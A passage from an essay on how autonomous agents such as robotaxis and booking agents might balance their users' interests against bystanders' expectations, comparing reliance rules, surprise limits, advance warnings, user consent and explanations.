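Real agents can't do this, and their estimates are likely to be worst for surprising actions. If taxis almost never make a U-turn on a street, the software has few examples of how people there react to one. An action's low probability also suggests that somebody may have planned on it not happening. The robotaxi that can't see behind the van might put the chance of a cyclist at 1% when it is really 5%. Under the reliance rule alone it would make the U-turn, but a 3-bit limit would stop it. Predictability here guards against the agent's own mistakes, which is close to Anthropic's reason for its default.

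Legal rules often come late or not at all. They do little for the landlord with 80 enquiries, and US courts are still deciding what a shopping agent may do on Amazon.

A different objection is that people won't trust an agent with divided loyalties. Someone who hires a buyer doesn't want him to worry about the seller's feelings. The agent's maker could also use other people's expectations as an excuse. Riedl and Desai point out that a company can secretly instruct a shopping agent to favour certain sellers. If agents were supposed to respect bystanders' expectations in general, the company could claim that the sellers had expected to be favoured.

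Desai and Riedl raise a related difficulty with Kolt's proposal to make agents consider a wider range of interests. They argue that weighing many people's interests can lead to paralysis unless somebody decides whose preferences come first.

This argument works well against a vague duty to please everyone, but less well against a narrow rule that the developer publishes. A user who knows that her agent won't invent a rival bid or book twelve tables can still trust it to get her the best deal by other means. She would find it much harder to trust an agent that gave hidden weight to strangers' interests, because she could never tell why she had lost a bargain. This favors a limit over a penalty, since "it won't do this without warning people" is easier for her to understand than a value of λ.

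Users are also bystanders to other people's agents. Suppose each surprising action earns an agent's user $3 and costs other people a total of $5. If everyone's agent does this once a day, each person gains $3 and loses $5 a day on average. They would all be better off if no agent did it, but each would still like her own agent to be the exception. So letting each user choose how considerate her agent is would work badly, and developers or lawmakers would have to set a minimum for everyone.

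The user may also sacrifice less than it seems. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* found that courteous vehicles could benefit themselves too, particularly in heavy traffic. That benefit doesn't extend to a user whose agent meets a stranger once on an empty road.

The best approach is probably to combine a reliance rule with a surprise limit as a backstop. The agent would serve its user, consider what others could lose by relying on reasonable expectations of it, and avoid very surprising actions when it can't tell who is relying on what. This approach would need an exception for emergencies, and the limit would have to vary from place to place. The limit needn't apply where the agent can see that nobody is affected, as on an empty street, and it shouldn't apply to the pension fund's trades.

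### Giving notice, asking the user and explaining

An agent can often avoid the conflict by changing what people expect. Suppose the robotaxi indicates, slows down and moves into position well before its U-turn, so that people nearby give the U-turn a probability of 60%, the bay 30% and the gap 10%. The U-turn would then surprise them by only 0.7 bits, which is less than either alternative and within a 3-bit limit. It is also worth the most to the passenger, so the surprise penalty favours it at any λ. The reliance rule allows it too if the warning gives the cyclist time to slow down comfortably.

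Warning others of a surprising action works only if they notice the warning and can act on it. An agent also mustn't use the warning to push people aside. If a car indicates and then forces its way in, the driver it cuts off is less surprised but still has to brake. Warning others can also harm the user more than the action would have helped, as it would if a pension fund told a few large rivals that it was about to sell.

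The agent can also ask its user. Before it books twelve tables, it could tell her that the restaurants might lose money and offer to book two instead. If she agrees, the agent can give up some of her advantage without being disloyal. Kolt asks how often, and in which circumstances, an agent should seek its user's consent. Asking makes sense when the decision is unusual, the effect on others is significant and there is time to wait. A robotaxi can't ask its passenger about a gap that will close in two seconds, and a user who gets 30 questions a day will start approving everything without reading it.

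The user's consent covers only what she herself is willing to give up or risk. She can accept a longer walk to the clinic, but she can't accept a risk on the cyclist's behalf. If she tells the agent to book all twelve tables anyway, the restaurants still lose just as much. The agent should then either refuse or tell the restaurants that most of the bookings are provisional, so the restaurants can decline them.

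Desai and Riedl propose using research on explainable AI so that users can stop an agent before it makes a mistake, or correct the mistake afterwards. Bystanders need a different kind of explanation. A robotaxi's passenger might want to know why it chose the clinic's door over the bay, but the driver behind only needs to know that it is about to turn.

A later explanation can let the driver know whether to expect the same thing again and whom to hold responsible, though it can't give back the time she lost or undo a collision. If a robotaxi stops suddenly because a child has run out from behind a van, a message on its rear screen could tell the driver behind that this was an emergency and not how it usually drives. An agent may have to leave out part of the reason to protect its user. For example, when it cancels a restaurant booking, it can apologise and release the table as early as possible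 without revealing that the user is in hospital.
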